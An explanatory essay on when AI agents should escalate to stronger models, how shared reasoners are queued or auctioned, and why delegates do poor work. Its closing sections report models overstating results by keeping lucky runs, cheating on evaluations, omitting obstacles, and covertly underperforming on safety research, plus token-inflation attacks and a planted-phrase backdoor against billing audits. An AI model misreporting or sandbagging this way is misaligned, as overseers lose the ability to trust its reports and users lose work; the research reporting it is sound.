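Good calibration isn't enough either. An agent that solves 60% of its problems and always estimates its chance of success at 0.6 is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't help it choose which problems to escalate. A score called AUROC measures how well estimates separate successes from failures. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

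Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that three strong models of the time were poor at judging their own work. Each model attempted 100 hard programming tasks, and a second copy of it then reviewed each repair and estimated the chance that it worked. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded on 22% of the tasks, but its average estimate was 77%. GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded on 35% and estimated 73%, and Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 27% and estimated 61%. The estimates were also nearly the same for good and bad repairs, with AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.58 (0.5 is chance), so correcting for a constant excess would not show which repairs worked.

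Doubts that arose during the work were no more reliable. Claude's confidence fell in 97% of attempts, by an average of 46 points in those that succeeded and 38 points in those that failed. An agent that escalated whenever it lost confidence would have handed over many attempts that were going well. Instructing the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence by up to 15 points. But for GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered the estimates for good and bad repairs by about the same amount, and a simple statistical correction did better.

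In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) instead trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to predict whether it would succeed. The model made six attempts at each task in a text-based household game and stated its confidence at every step. The main part of the reward for stating confidence was 1 − (*c* − *Y*)², where *c* is the stated confidence and *Y* is 1 if the attempt eventually succeeded and 0 if it failed. Under this formula, a model with a 70% chance of success earns the most reward on average by stating 0.7. Training reduced the average gap between stated confidence and actual success from 0.42 to below 0.12.

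The model mostly learned to predict which tasks it would fail, and it could do this from the first step. It was much worse at distinguishing good attempts from bad ones at the same task. Its confidence would therefore be more useful for routing a task before work begins than for deciding whether to abandon an attempt halfway.

An agent can also decide when to ask for help by using the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing text) instead of its stated confidence. *LEASH* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) recorded the activations of small models as they succeeded and failed at computer tasks. Its system escalates a new task to Claude Opus 5 when the current activations look more like the failures. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the small model, the system solved 73.7% of tasks at 41 cents each, while Opus alone solved 72.9% at 51 cents. Escalating the same share of tasks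 at random solved 61.7%. The full system also makes Opus reconsider its actions when the small model's activations look bad. Without that feature it solved 67.9%, so choosing when to escalate accounts for only about half of the 12-point lead over random escalation.

An agent that accurately estimates its chance of being right still has to apply the right threshold for acting rather than escalating. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju asked eight models to make predictions, told them how accurate such predictions usually were, and let them choose whether to escalate. The accuracy at which a model became more likely to act than to escalate ranged from 53% to over 100%, so some models would usually escalate even when certain to be right. In one test, an error cost four times as much as escalating, so the correct threshold was 75%. Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly 62.0% of the time, and 78.8% when the researchers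 told it the costs and let it reason at length.

Further training on worked examples of the calculation raised the score to 100%, even for a type of decision not in the training data. When the researchers withheld the accuracy figure, the trained model made one up and its score fell to about 84%. These results suggest that the escalation calculation is easy to teach and that the hard part is getting a reliable accuracy estimate to use in it.

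### When the stronger model may fail too

The threshold treats *q* as the same for every problem, but a problem that a weak model can't solve is often hard for a strong one too. Suppose an agent has a belief of 0.5 that its answer is right, and the stronger model would also be right only half the time. Submitting the answer has an expected cost of $5. Escalating has an expected cost of $6, because the agent pays $1 and is just as likely to end up with a wrong answer. The agent would escalate under the general threshold of 0.80, but the correct *q* for this problem lowers the threshold to 0.40, so it should submit its answer.

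The agent therefore needs to estimate both how likely it is to fail alone and how much the stronger model would improve its chances. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026) points out that escalation improves accuracy only on problems where the current model is wrong and the next answer is right. A difficulty score may predict the weak model's failures very well but still be a poor guide to escalation, because the strong model fails on many of the same problems. *Signed Rescue Routing* (2026) also counts the cases where only the small model is right. It scores these as −1 and the cases where only the large model is right as +1, and its router estimates the net effect of escalating.

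Shaikh's test on real models shows how much *q* can vary. Two Qwen2.5-Coder models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, each attempted 257 short programming problems. The small model solved 160 and the large one 208, or 81%. But the large model solved only 54 of the 97 problems that the small one had failed. Its reliability was 56% on those problems and 96% on the rest. Even with perfect escalation, the two models could have solved only 214 problems, because both failed the other 43.

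Shaikh published three predictions before the test. One was that the belief, which Shaikh computed from the small model's uncertainty about each token, would become more informative as the attempt went on. It did, and its AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.76. Another was that escalating partway through would beat both a router and a cascade at equal cost. Shaikh compared it only with a cascade that let the small model finish and then escalated its least confident answers. Both methods reached about 75% accuracy, but escalating partway used 30% fewer tokens. The third prediction was that this advantage would shrink as calibration got worse, which Shaikh did not test on real models.

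The test also used one fixed threshold, so it provides no evidence on whether the optimal thresholds are worth computing. Shaikh reports that escalating partway took about as much computation as using the small model alone, but this figure measures computation by counting tokens. The large model has nearly five times as many parameters, so each of its tokens takes considerably more computation.

### Learning from results when to ask

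An agent doesn't need to estimate its own chances of success if a separate program learns from experience when advice tends to help. In *Ask Your Advisor*, Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026) built such a program, ARIA, for systems in which an executor model can consult an advisor model. ARIA decides when the executor should ask and leaves both models unchanged, whereas in Anthropic's advisor tool the executor makes that decision itself.

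ARIA can call the advisor before the executor's next instruction, when a lack of progress triggers a new plan, and just before the executor delivers its result. At each point, it looks up the situation in a table with 24 states. Each state combines one of four stages of the work, one of three kinds of evidence (no output yet, clean output or an error), and whether the advisor has already given advice on this task.

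During training, ARIA sometimes chose at random whether to consult the advisor. For each state, it recorded how tasks turned out after it consulted and after it did not. A solved task scored 1 and a failed one 0, minus a penalty for each consultation. For software repairs the penalty was about 0.03, so a consultation was worthwhile if it raised the chance of success by more than about three percentage points. After training, ARIA takes whichever action had the higher average score in its current state.

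Sowietzki and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash as the executor and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the advisor, and allowed at most four consultations per task. They compared ARIA with ten other arrangements on 50 repairs from SWE-bench Verified. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Arrangement | Solved | Cost of 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Executor alone | 18.0% | $11.48 |
| Advice once, at the start | 24.0% | $10.90 |
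| Advice at random contact points | 28.0% | $17.33 |
| Orchestrator model decides when to ask | 29.3% | $15.77 |
| Router | 30.0% | $25.03 |
| Cascade with a separate scorer | 31.3% | $22.61 |
| Advice at every contact point, up to four times | 34.0% | $21.39 |
| Advice at the start, at the end and when stuck | 41.3% | $21.50 |
| ARIA | 48.0% | $22.09 |
| Cascade in which the executor's model checks the answer | 52.0% | $59.68 |
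| Advisor alone | 62.0% | $45.90 |

The gap between the executor and the advisor is 44 points. ARIA recovered 30 of them, or 68%, at 48% of the advisor's cost. The advisor alone solved seven more tasks than ARIA for an extra $23.81, or $3.40 per additional task. Giving the advisor all the work is therefore cheaper overall if a failed repair costs more than $3.40, as it would if it cost $10, like a wrong answer in the earlier example.

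Timing mattered, because the random arrangement consulted the advisor 2.5 times per task, nearly as often as ARIA's 2.8, but its solve rate was 20 percentage points lower. More than half of ARIA's consultations came just before delivery. The arrangement that asked at every contact point probably did worse because it often used up its four consultations before reaching that stage. With a limit of ten, it solved about 55%, at a higher cost and with nearly twice as many consultations as ARIA. Asking just before delivery also gives the executor another round of revision if the advisor objects. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from this extra round.

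Timing made less difference on other work. On command-line tasks, ARIA solved 34.7%, compared with 30.7% for random timing, a difference within the variation between runs. Asking at the start, at the end and when stuck did as well as ARIA on these tasks. In simulated customer service, ARIA solved 93.3%, compared with 85.8% for random timing, though the agent with random timing also asked for help about 12% less often.

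ARIA may also overestimate the value of advice on very hard problems. For software repairs, Sowietzki and colleagues excluded tasks that neither of the two models had solved from its training data.

The failures that remained with ARIA mostly had a different cause. When the executor worked alone, 86% of its failures came mainly from poor verification, such as declaring a repair finished without checking it properly. With ARIA, this share fell to 34%, and the most common problem, in 58% of failures, was that the executor ignored the advice. These percentages are rough, because a language model classified the failures and a human reviewer agreed with it on only seven of the ten ARIA cases they both examined. But the reviewer also confirmed that when the advisor's last message warned that the work was off track, the executor had received the warning and declared the task complete anyway. In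 a system like this, *q* is the executor's chance of success once it has the advice, which can be well below the advisor's own success rate.

### Robots that call a cloud model

A software agent can usually discard a failed attempt and give the stronger model the original problem, but a robot often can't, because its actions change what it has to do next. *Know When to Escalate* (Zhang, Xiang and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a robot that displaces the object it is trying to pick up. The scene looks much the same, but the next grasp fails, and the robot may keep repeating the failed action.

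This weakens the case for waiting. In the earlier example, the plan to wait for a test cost $1.22, assuming the stronger model would still be 90% reliable if the test failed. If the agent's mistakes had reduced that to 50%, escalating after a failed test would cost $6 and the whole plan would cost $2.02, so escalating at once for $2 would be slightly better.

A robot that calls a cloud model for every action stands idle while it waits for each reply. Zhang and colleagues' CARE system switches control between a local model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the cloud. The local model also serves as a critic, under different instructions. The critic reads the recent history and the local model's proposed action, then scores how safe it is to leave the local model in control. The cloud model takes over when the score falls to a lower threshold, and hands back control only when the score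 reaches a higher one. With a single threshold, small changes in the score could switch control back and forth in the middle of a recovery.

The researchers tested CARE only in simulators, so the results don't reflect the effects of noisy sensors, hardware faults or unreliable networks. The table shows success rates and the median time between actions.

| Simulated tasks | Local alone | Cloud alone | CARE |
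|---|---|---|---|
| Rearranging objects (Habitat) | 64.2%, 0.78 s | 91.7%, 4.61 s | 92.5%, 0.80 s |
| Household tasks (EmbodiedBench) | 40.0%, 0.85 s | 80.0%, 4.41 s | 75.0%, 3.14 s |
| Tabletop tasks (VLABench) | 71.2%, 0.53 s | 85.0%, 2.47 s | 87.5%, 1.31 s |

CARE sent between a quarter and about a third of its requests to the cloud. On Habitat, it completed just one more of the 120 tasks than the cloud model did, so the main benefit there was speed. On EmbodiedBench, where the local model was weakest, CARE needed the cloud more often and saved less time.

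Zhang and colleagues also compared CARE with calling the cloud model at random or at regular intervals, using the 43 Habitat tasks that the local model had failed alone. When 30% to 50% of requests went to the cloud, CARE solved 38 to 40 of these tasks and the other two methods solved 32 to 34. At about 20%, the three methods performed similarly, perhaps because the cloud model had too few turns to complete a recovery.

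A model that takes over partway also needs to know what has already happened. In CARE, both models share a record of completed steps, failed actions and recent observations. The researchers restarted 20 Habitat episodes from the point of handover and varied only how much of this record the incoming model received. It completed all 20 episodes with the full record but only five with no record.

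## How should scarce reasoning be shared among many agents?

The escalation threshold is based on a fixed fee for consulting the stronger model. If hundreds of agents consult the same central reasoner, each request makes others wait, so the part of the fee that accounts for delay rises with demand. Someone also has to decide which requests the reasoner should answer first and which it should refuse.

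### Waiting for a central reasoner

In the simplest model of a queue, requests arrive at random, the time each one needs also varies at random, and a single server answers them one at a time. The average time from request to answer is

service time ÷ (1 − utilisation),

where the service time is the average time the server spends on one request, and utilisation is the share of the time that it is busy. At 50% utilisation, a reasoner with a service time of one minute delivers its answers after two minutes on average. At 90% it takes ten minutes, because the server has few idle moments in which to catch up after a burst of requests.

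An agent notices only its own wait, but its request also delays the others. Together, the two add up to the service time divided by (1 − utilisation)². For the one-minute reasoner, they split as follows:

| Utilisation | Agent's own time to an answer | Total delay it causes for others |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 80% | 5 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 90% | 10 minutes | 90 minutes |
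| 95% | 20 minutes | 380 minutes |

At 90% utilisation, an agent that counts only its own ten minutes ignores most of the delay its request causes. It will ask too often unless something forces it to account for the rest.

*Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) explains that real services differ from this model in several ways: requests come in bursts, one processor works on many of them at once, and some answers are far longer than others. Because lengths vary, a few very long proofs can delay everyone's short questions. A standard correction for this variation multiplies the simple model's waiting time by (1 + *C*²)/2, where *C* is the standard deviation of the service time divided by its average. At 90% utilisation, the wait before the one-minute reasoner starts on a request is 9 minutes in the simple model, where *C* is 1. It would be 4.5 minutes if every request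 took exactly one minute, and 22.5 minutes if *C* were 2.

*Late but Valuable* (2026) measured congestion on a single graphics processor that ran Qwen3-8B for simulated laboratories with deadlines. The share of answers using reasoning that were valid and on time fell from 79.2% with 8 simultaneous requests to 1.4% with 56. The average answer time rose from 39 to 87 seconds, so the processor handled seven times as many requests in little more than twice the time. Most of the delay came from the processor writing each answer at about half the speed. The share of late answers depends on the deadlines chosen, but the experiment shows how a moderate slowdown can make nearly all of a reasoner's work useless.

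Shortening the reasoning saves more time on a busy server than on an idle one. If the one-minute reasoner at 90% utilisation cut its service time by one second, the average time to an answer would fall from 600 seconds to 513. *Queueing-Aware Optimization of Reasoning Tokens for Accuracy-Latency Trade-offs in LLM Servers* (2026) therefore sets a reasoning length for each type of task by weighing the gain in accuracy against the delay for all users.

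### What pooling gains and risks

Suppose two groups of agents each have their own reasoner, which averages one minute per request and is busy 80% of the time. Requests wait four minutes on average. If the groups share one queue that feeds both reasoners, the average wait falls to about 1.8 minutes, because neither reasoner sits idle while requests wait for the other. This is consistent with the rule of thumb in Third Bit's *Pooled vs. Separate Queues* (2026) that separate queues roughly double the wait at this utilisation.

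Sunar, Tu and Ziya (2021) point out that this well-known result covers identical servers and identical jobs that make no decisions. Agents decide whether to escalate, so if pooling shortens the wait, more of them will find it worthwhile, and the extra requests will use up part of the gain. Their jobs also differ in length, so quick questions that once had a reasoner to themselves may end up behind half-hour proofs. Mandelbaum and Reiman also advised caution about pooling in *On Pooling in Queueing Networks*, which compared specialised servers with a single flexible one.

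Agents that depend on one reasoner also all lose access when it goes down. If each reasoner is down 1% of the time, two that fail independently are both down only 0.01% of the time. A shared reasoner may also give every agent the same wrong answer, an error they would not discover by comparing answers.

### Assigning work by bids

A first-come, first-served queue doesn't account for how much each request matters. In central planning, an orchestrator assigns tasks to agents, so it needs information about what each task requires and what each agent can do. Kim and colleagues found that the value of an orchestrator varied greatly by type of task. In bidding, the agents supply some of the information that an orchestrator would need.

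Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, described the classic bidding procedure, which Smith tried out in a simulated network that maps vehicle traffic. Some of the computers in the network have sensors, and others have the processing power to interpret the signals. They find each other in four steps:

1. A computer with a task announces it. The announcement contains a short description, the qualifications required, the form that a bid should take and a deadline.
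2. Idle computers that qualify compare the announcements they have received and bid on the one that suits them best.
3. The announcer ranks the bids and awards the task, without waiting for the deadline if a bid is already good enough.
4. The winner does the work and reports the result, either at the end or in instalments.

The announcer and the bidders choose each other. In the traffic example, the announcer picks bidders whose sensors are spread across its area, while a computer with sensors bids to the nearest announcer. The winner can split its task and announce the parts. No single breakdown stops the whole network from assigning work, and if the winner breaks down, the announcer can offer the task again.

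When nearly every computer is busy, task announcements go unanswered and only congest the network, so idle computers announce that they are available instead. This version suits a central reasoner in heavy demand, which could announce when it is free and choose among the waiting tasks.

Smith recommends the protocol for problems that split into large, fairly independent pieces. The bids describe abilities, such as a computer's position and sensors, and include no price. Smith's computers all served one system, so exaggerating a bid had no benefit, and they could report their sensors accurately. An agent bidding on a reasoning task has to report its chance of success, which is much less certain.

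### An auction for one answer

Prices make it possible to compare requests from agents with different needs. Suppose three agents want to use a central reasoner that has time for only one more request. The reasoner is right 90% of the time, and a wrong answer costs any of the agents $10. Working alone, agent A would be right 10% of the time, B 40% and C 60%. Access is therefore worth $10 × (0.9 − 0.1) = $8 to A, $5 to B and $3 to C.

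In a second-price auction, the agents bid in secret, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If all three bid their true values, A wins, pays $5 and comes out $3 ahead. A can't do better by bidding differently, because any bid above $5 wins at the same price and any bid below $5 loses. B could win only by bidding more than $8, and would then pay $8 for something worth $5.

The same reasoning works for any numbers. Let *v* be an agent's value and *m* the highest rival bid. Winning is worth *v* − *m*, and a bid of *v* wins exactly when that is positive. A higher bid changes the result only when *m* lies between *v* and the bid, and then the agent wins at a loss. A lower bid changes the result only when *m* lies between the bid and *v*, and then the agent misses a profit. So the agent does best by bidding its true value, whatever the others do. If winners paid their own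 bids, A would want to bid just over $5 and would have to guess B's bid.

The $5 A pays also equals what the others lose when A wins, since B would otherwise have had the slot. The auction thus charges A for a kind of harm that agents in an ordinary queue can ignore.

But an agent can bid only what it believes the help is worth. Suppose A wrongly estimates that it has a 95% chance of being right alone. It expects no benefit from asking, so it doesn't bid. B wins and pays $3, and the reasoner's time produces $5 of benefit instead of the $8 it would have produced by helping A. Overconfidence like A's was common in the tests of self-assessment described earlier.

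When agents bid to do work, overconfidence instead makes an agent offer too low a price and win too often. *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) asked six models to predict their success on 93 software repairs. Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.2 each solved 80.6%, but Gemini's average prediction was 92.9% and GPT-5.2's was 63.2%. Gemini also predicted that it would use about 1,800 tokens per task, but it used about 56,000.

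Fradkin and Krishnan then calculated the lowest price each model should accept if it earned the price for a success and lost $2 for a failure:

(token cost + $2 × (1 − *p*)) ÷ *p*,

where *p* is its predicted chance of success. At Gemini's average prediction, the risk of failure adds 15 cents to the price. At GPT-5.2's it adds $1.16, and at the true success rate it would add 48 cents. In the simulation, a model won a task if its price was below a random limit between zero and $1. Gemini won 84.6% of the time and GPT-5.2 only 5.4%, although they were equally good at the work.

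Letting agents learn to bid doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026), the training method judged each result against the agent's recent average profit. As competition reduced profits, even winning bids counted as failures, and the agents learned to bid too low. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) found that language models competing as sellers cut their prices below cost, and it also studied fraud by a single agent posing as several sellers. Bidders in a second-price auction can also collude. If B agreed to stay out, A would pay only $3.

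### An economy in which agents go bankrupt

In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), mainly at Harvard and MIT, used a market to decide both which agent acts and which agents survive. All the agents in each experiment are built on the same model but have different instructions for when to act and what to do. Each agent also has a fixed bid and a store of virtual money.

At each step, the agents whose conditions for acting are met bid in an auction for the right to act. The winner pays its full bid to the agent that acted before it. The first agent in the sequence pays the system instead. The last agent to act normally collects the reward for the task.

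Suppose a planner bids 2, an executor bids 3 and a verifier bids 4, and a correct answer earns 10. The planner pays 2 and receives 3, the executor pays 3 and receives 4, and the verifier pays 4 and receives 10. All three make a profit, although only the verifier is paid for the answer. If the answer is wrong, only the verifier loses money. But if this keeps happening, the verifier goes bankrupt, and then nobody pays the executor for work that leads to wrong answers.

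Agents also pay regular rent, so even an agent that never acts runs out of money. The system replaces bankrupt agents with altered copies of the richest ones or corrected versions of those that failed. It sets a new agent's bid slightly above the highest competing bid, which guarantees the agent one trial. The bid never changes after that. Agents therefore don't need to judge their own value. Qi and colleagues also tried letting the language model choose the bids, but the fixed rule worked best.

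On a set of mathematics problems, populations of agents built on Llama-3.1-8B averaged 43.9% across runs, so a typical population did worse than the same model working alone, which scores 51.9%. The paper's headline result comes from the best run, which improved from 15.9% to 57.0% and beat the lone model even though each agent could write only short messages.

On 20 financial research questions, the populations averaged 52.5% and a lone agent scored 45.0%, a difference of one and a half questions. The average fell to 48.0% without the auction and to 26.0% without corrected versions of failed agents, so learning from bankruptcies seems to have mattered much more than the auction. GEA, a method in which agents improve by sharing experience without a market, scored 50.0%.

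The population's advantage over a lone agent was also modest in a chip-design task, where it reduced a combined measure of energy and delay to 39.3, versus 43.1 for one agent using the same model. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) reports that the populations had only 10 to 17 agents and that the team still plans to compare them with a single model given equal computing power.

### A planning hub against a market

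Rohit Krishnan compared planning and bidding more directly in Strange Loop Canon's *Why Coase needs Hayek*. Krishnan wrote 15 tasks, five each in coding, reasoning and synthesis, and tested three arrangements on them. The first was a strong model working alone. The second was a hub that split each task among three workers, had the result criticised and then revised it. The third was a market in which three models bid for the whole task, a judge assessed the winner's answer, and another model could try if that answer failed.

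| Arrangement | Average score out of 10 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Market | 7.2 | $1.34 |
| Strong model alone | 7.2 | $1.69 |
| Planning hub | 6.7 | $5.33 |

The hub cost four times as much as the market and did worse. The market's advantage was concentrated in the reasoning tasks, where it scored 7.1, compared with 5.2 for the hub and 5.1 for the lone model. One probability problem that only the market ever solved could account for this lead, since scoring ten instead of zero on one of the five reasoning tasks would raise the average by two points. In coding, the lone model did best, and no worker was found in four of the market's 15 runs.

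Krishnan acknowledges that the sample is small. The market and the hub also differed in more than who assigned the work. The market could retry with a different model, while the hub used resources on splitting, criticism and revision. A central planner could also hand over whole tasks and retry them.

Fradkin and Krishnan tested that alternative on 50 software repairs. A central router, GPT-5.2-pro, read the task descriptions and assigned each one to one of six models. The market used the same models and allowed the same number of attempts. The models solved 27 tasks when the router assigned them and 23 when the market did. An earlier run of the same market had solved 29, so the difference could easily be chance. The two experiments give some reason to avoid splitting tasks needlessly, but they don't show that bidding is a better way to choose workers than using a planner.

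### The case for a central model

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could run an economy well, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among people who can't pass all of it on. AI systems may be able to pass on much more. In his 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel imagines a company run by one central model. The model would send out specialised copies of itself and absorb what they learned, so it would know about every customer conversation and engineering decision. It could also use enormous amounts of computation on the few decisions worth billions.

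Patel gives this picture only a 25% chance of being roughly right. He also still sees a role for markets outside the company, since a plan can drift from reality unless profits and losses correct it. Patel assumes that copies would faithfully pursue the company's interests, but they might not. Identical copies might also share a mistake that a more varied group would catch.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, set out conditions under which control should move to the centre. In their model, local managers and a headquarters each decide how much effort to invest in a business. The number λ measures how many times more valuable that effort becomes when headquarters coordinates the local branches. The number α is the share of a manager's contribution that the manager could achieve without headquarters. With two branches, central ownership is certain to be better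 if

λ > 1 + 3α.

Managers who own their branches work harder because they keep more of what they create. Central control loses that incentive, so coordination has to make up for it by raising the value of effort. If α is 0.2, for example, it has to raise that value by more than 60%.

This comparison applies only if headquarters can obtain the managers' knowledge. If the knowledge can't leave the manager, the model favours local ownership. Headquarters must also be able to process what it receives. With *N* similar branches, of which it can handle *K*, the condition becomes

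λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

With five branches and α still at 0.2, λ must exceed 1.3 if headquarters can handle all five, but 3.25 if it can handle only two. AI could help the centre by turning local know-how into data and by increasing *K*, the number of branches it can handle. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point to the bakery chain Mrs. Fields Cookies, which was already using a central computer system in the 1980s to tell its shops when to bake and when to hand out free samples.

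They also describe reasons why decisions would stay local. Some knowledge concerns cases too rare to learn from data, privacy laws may prevent a company from pooling information, and a rover on Mars can't wait for instructions from Earth. Their model is about people who need a reason to invest effort. A company's own AI agents may not bargain over profits, which would remove one argument for local control. The limits on knowledge and processing would remain.

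### What would make each side right

Bidding has an advantage if agents have information about their own chances of success that a planner lacks. Suppose a solved task is worth $10. A cheap agent solves half of tasks at $1 per attempt, and a strong agent solves 80% at $4, independently of the cheap one. Always using either agent yields an average of $4 per task after costs, and so does always running both. If both agents could predict perfectly whether they would succeed, and bid only when they would, the average would rise to $6.90. The cheap agent would take every task it could solve and the strong agent would take what it could solve of the rest, so no money would be spent on failed attempts.

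This calculation follows the theoretical model of Fradkin and Krishnan, who compare the market only with fixed assignments and with running both agents. A cascade with a free check would yield $6 even if the agents knew nothing about their own abilities, so perfect bidding is worth only 90 cents more than trying and checking in this example. A market that pays only for success would also have to pay for a check.

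Central planning has the advantage if past results predict success as well as the agents' own bids do. In another run of the 50 repairs, the researchers told each model its past success rate and how overconfident it had been, and the market solved 28 tasks instead of 23. That gain is within the variation between runs, and even if it is real, it came from records that a central router could have used directly. A better test would compare how well a router chooses with those records alone and with the agents' bids added.

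A planner also works better when tasks affect one another, provided it can consider them together. A market works better for separate tasks with different owners, who may refuse to reveal their costs or take orders from a common planner. Fradkin and Krishnan expect a mixture, in which agents name their prices and a central system gives less weight to bids from agents with poor records.

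## Why might a delegate do poor work, and can payment prevent it?

A market or a router can favour delegates with good records only if someone can tell good work from bad. In what economists call the principal-agent problem, a principal gives a task to an agent whose interests differ from its own, and the agent can exploit whatever the principal doesn't see. A delegator usually can't see how much effort the delegate made or how skilled it is.

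If the delegator can check the results, they give some evidence of whether the delegate is good or poor. Suppose a good delegate gets 90% of answers right, a poor one gets 70%, and the delegator is equally likely to have either. One wrong answer raises the chance that it has the poor one from 50% to 75%. The wrong answer doesn't show why the delegate is poor, because a strong model that cuts its reasoning short and a weak model that does its best might both be right 70% of the time.

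An AI delegate often involves two parties, a model and the company that runs it. The company can make money by saving computation. The model has no expenses of its own, and Tomašev and colleagues think most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda. But training can reward something other than what the user wants, so a model may do poor work even when nobody profits from it.

### Serving a cheaper model

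The simplest shortcut described earlier is to run a cheaper model than the one advertised, which *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) calls model substitution. Even occasional substitution can be profitable. If a seller's costs were proportional to Anthropic's prices, sending one in ten Fable 5.2 requests to Haiku 5.5 would save it almost 10%.

Some variation between sellers is legitimate. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tested sellers that declared different numerical precisions for the same model, so a buyer who specifies only the model's name may get either version.

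The strongest evidence that sellers actually substitute one model for another concerns unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 services that resell access to well-known models, including in countries where the official services are unavailable. They found the services' addresses in the code behind 187 research papers. They tested eight models at three of the services with a program that sends selected questions and matches the replies to known models. In 11 of the 24 cases, the best match was a different model from the one on sale.

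Several of these mismatches would have saved the seller money. One service's GPT-4o-mini resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and two services' GPT-5 resembled GLM-4-9B, another small open model. But in four of the 11 cases, the match was a larger or newer model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A seller trying to cut costs would have no reason to do that, so some of the matches may be mistakes. In tests on known models, the program wrongly flagged 3% of honest services and missed 5% of substitutions. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about one of 24 honest services, so mistakes probably don't explain all 11 mismatches.

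However, substitution doesn't seem to explain the largest drop in quality. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered 83.8% of the questions on MedQA, a medical exam, through Google's own service but only about 37% through each reseller. Yet the program identified the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash in all three cases. The resellers may have changed a setting or cut replies short, but the audit can't show what happened.

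A buyer can also miss a substitution by testing the service only on tasks where the two models perform similarly. On GPQA, a test of advanced science questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.9% and the real GPT-4o-mini scored 44.6%. On competition mathematics, the scores were 3.3% and 14.4%.

### Charging for reasoning that the buyer can't see

A seller can also run the right model but overstate how many tokens the model generated. Many providers charge for every reasoning token but show the buyer only a summary of them. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) gives an example of a request that used 2,624 reasoning tokens. According to *CoIn* (2025), reasoning tokens often outnumber answer tokens by more than ten to one, so most of the bill can be for text the buyer never sees.

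The seller could report too many tokens. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) describes a subtler method, in which the seller adds an instruction to think in as many steps as possible. The model then produces every token on the bill, so an accurate token count would not expose the padding.

Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Token Inflation*, tested three proposed ways to audit these bills and defeated all of them. In one of these, CoIn, the seller commits to its reasoning in blocks of 256 tokens, and an auditor checks whether a sample of the blocks is relevant to the answer. The researchers padded the genuine reasoning with repeated copies of itself. The copies were as relevant as the originals, so the auditor accepted them. The token count rose by 1,469% on average, which would turn an honest bill of $100 into one of $1,569. Rejecting exact copies didn't solve the problem, because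 adding a few tokens to each copy made it unique and still allowed an increase of 687%.

Another audit uses a model to estimate, from the question and answer, how long the reasoning should have been. The seller supplies the model's training data. The researchers planted a phrase in that data, and the model learned to associate it with long reasoning. When the phrase appeared in an answer, the estimate rose by 247% on average.

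The third audit covers reasoning that the buyer can read. The token count is still ambiguous, because the same word can be one token or several. This audit adds up the evidence from many requests, so small undercounts can hide large overcharges. Hoque and colleagues overstated every tenth request by 10,000 tokens and understated the others by 41. The audit did not detect the resulting 50.85% increase in the total.

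That last result probably overstates the danger. The figures imply that an average request used about 1,900 reasoning tokens, or roughly 8,000 characters of English. English text almost never has more tokens than characters, so a buyer could reject many of the inflated reports of almost 12,000 tokens each just by counting characters. Overstating every tenth request by 1,000 tokens would usually pass this check but would raise the bill by only about 4%.

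These experiments show what a dishonest seller could do, but none found a company overcharging its customers. Charging a fixed price per answer would remove the reason to inflate the count. But the seller would also keep everything it saved by reasoning less, so the buyer would have more cause to worry about shortcuts.

### Reporting more success than there was

Poor work is harder to notice when the delegate also writes the report on it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a new method for training AI. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time to run experiments. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen. The method from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for slower training, and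 Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models reported better results than they had achieved. When their methods didn't work, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept good scores that were due to chance. If a useless method's scores have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, which looks like progress if the report omits the other nine. Fable 5's report mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. The delegator therefore had to examine the experiments as well as the reports, which took up some of the time delegation was supposed to save.

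Cheating also makes a model's skill hard to measure. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the length of programming task, in hours of work for a skilled person, that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports an estimate of 11.3 hours if attempts that involved cheating count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR considered neither figure reliable. A delegator that chose its delegates by their past results would have the same difficulty.

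The problem has continued in later models. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found that both were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work.

### Holding back without refusing

A model can also work below its ability without saying so. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that GPT-6 Astra had done this. Staff had noticed that Astra abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, one project made no progress for days until the researchers switched to another model.

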